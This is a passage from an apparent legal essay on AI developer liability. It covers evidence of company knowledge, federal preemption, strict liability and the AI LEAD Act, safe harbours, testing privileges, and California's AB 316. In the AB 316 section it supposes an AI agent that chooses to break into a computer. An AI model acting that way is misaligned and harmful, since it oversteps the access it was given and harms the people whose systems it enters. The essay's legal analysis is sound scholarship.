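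An injured person cannot sue a company merely for breaking the Accord, but the Accord could still affect ordinary lawsuits because it creates evidence of what companies and their directors knew. An auditor's criticism becomes the company's knowledge once it reaches the safety team. The board committee gives directors the kind of reporting system that *Caremark* requires, which protects them from the accusation that they had none. But the committee also brings them red flags, and shareholders can usually inspect board minutes before they sue.

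If a developer's roadmap schedules a safeguard for June and someone is hurt in April, the plaintiff can cite the roadmap to show that the company knew how to reduce the risk. The federal rule on later repairs would not exclude it, because the company published it before the injury. The developer could answer that installing every safeguard at once is impossible, and that a sensible schedule is evidence of care.

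The Accord may also raise the standard for companies that never signed it. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that courts can demand more than an industry's usual precautions, and they seldom accept less without a good reason. Once six leading developers have outside auditors, a rival of similar size that doesn't have one will have to explain why.

### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, but as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that overrides it or the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and by July 2026 the federal government had not challenged either state law, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The firm thought the Illinois law was more exposed to a challenge because of its audit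 requirement.

Two drafts in Congress would change this. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Their draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

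Such a law might also block injury suits. A ban on laws "targeting" AI development seems to leave ordinary negligence alone, because negligence applies to everyone, but courts sometimes find that federal law overrides state-law claims even when Congress did not say so. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her claim conflicted with that choice, even though the federal statute preserved liability under state law. An AI company could make a similar argument if a federal agency deliberately left it free to choose its own safeguards.

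Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### Strict liability and the AI LEAD Act

Some reformers want to extend strict liability to AI, which would make a company's knowledge of risk matter less. In May 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) supported an Illinois bill that would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm. If passed, the bill would settle the argument, raised by OpenAI and Character.AI, over whether chatbots are products or services. Gabriel Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, because strict liability makes a company pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution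 would have prevented, and so may discourage products whose benefits go mostly to other people. His objection is fair, but strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for hazards that nobody else knows how to find.

The AI LEAD Act combines the two approaches. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, developers would be liable for negligent design, including inadequate testing or auditing, and for inadequate warnings. They would also be strictly liable for some defective systems. The testing provision directly addresses a company's temptation to avoid looking for risks. A plaintiff would still have to show that proper testing would have prevented the injury.

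LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937* indicates that the bill would override conflicting state laws but allow stronger state protections. The bill has support from both parties, but AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists no action since its introduction. The bill also conflicts with the White House's preference for voluntary commitments.

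### Safe harbours and a privilege for testing

Other proposals would reward safety work with protection from lawsuits. The most generous was Illinois's SB 3444, which covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), a developer would not have been liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

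OpenAI said in April that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil thought it "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior, another law professor, said fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the Illinois audit law, according to the Daily Herald.

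The critics have the better argument. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a developer that published a vague plan and then tested very little could escape liability for the largest disasters. The bill would have restored much of the incentive to avoid testing that an actual-knowledge rule creates, in the cases where testing matters most.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers only when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI for their clients, and only if the developer publishes the model's specifications and known limitations and promptly updates them. Unlike a distressed teenager, a professional can at least read a list of failures and check the output. California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, would have given some legal protection to developers whose models were certified by an approved private body. Its supporters hoped that developers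 would voluntarily submit to outside checks, but certifying bodies might compete for customers by being lenient.

A privilege would keep a company's tests out of court while leaving it liable, but judges have mostly refused to create one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the company to give an injured sailor the minutes of its ship's safety committee. The court said companies already have strong reasons to review safety, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. The $20 million calculation follows the same logic.

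Congress has occasionally made safety information privileged. Since 2005, hospitals have had a federal privilege for reports they prepare for patient safety organisations, though not for the original medical records. Another statute protects road safety data that local governments collect to apply for federal money. *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) arose from a woman's death at a junction in Washington state that the county had already asked for money to improve. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege for road safety data, but limited it to material that officials had gathered for the federal programme.

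A similar privilege for AI might cover reports that developers share with each other or with a government institute, while leaving the test results themselves open to discovery. That could help rivals learn from a failure with little harm to injured people. A privilege for all safety tests seems likely to do more harm than good. It would keep the testers' report from the injured user's family, and the evidence from hospitals and factories gives little reason to expect that it would lead to more testing. If punitive damages are what discourages testing, legislatures could instead bar them when a company promptly disclosed a hazard and took reasonable steps to fix it.

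*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models in good faith. If outsiders are free to find and report a hazard, a company cannot avoid learning about it by declining to test.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a developer might have argued that an AI agent's decision was an independent act that broke the causal chain between the developer's carelessness and the injury, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

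The law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can no longer deny responsibility because its agent chose to break into a computer, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. In a negligence case, those two arguments rely on much the same facts, so the law may change the wording of the defence more than the result. The plaintiff will still need evidence of what the developer knew or should have known, such as earlier incidents or tests in which an agent did something similar.
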